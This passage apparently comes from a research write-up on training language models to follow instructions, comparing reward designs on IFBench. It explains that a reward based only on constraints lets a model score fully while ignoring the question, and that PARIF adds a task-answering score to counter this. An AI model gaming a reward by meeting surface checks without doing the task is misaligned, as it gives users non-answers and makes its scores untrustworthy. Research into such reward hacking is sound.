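The quality measure recovered most of the loss on ordinary requests but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Much of the original gain may have depended on neglecting the task. But the runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt, and a different balance between the two rewards might have kept more of the gain.

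Tightening the criteria wouldn't by itself make a model answer the question. If the criteria cover only the constraints, an all-or-nothing reward gives full marks to a response that meets all of them and ignores the question. *PARIF* avoids this by multiplying the reward by a score for answering the question, in both the lenient and strict stages. Its gains of 4 to 14 points on IFBench are therefore less likely to come from neglecting the task, although that depends on another model's judgement of whether the question was answered.
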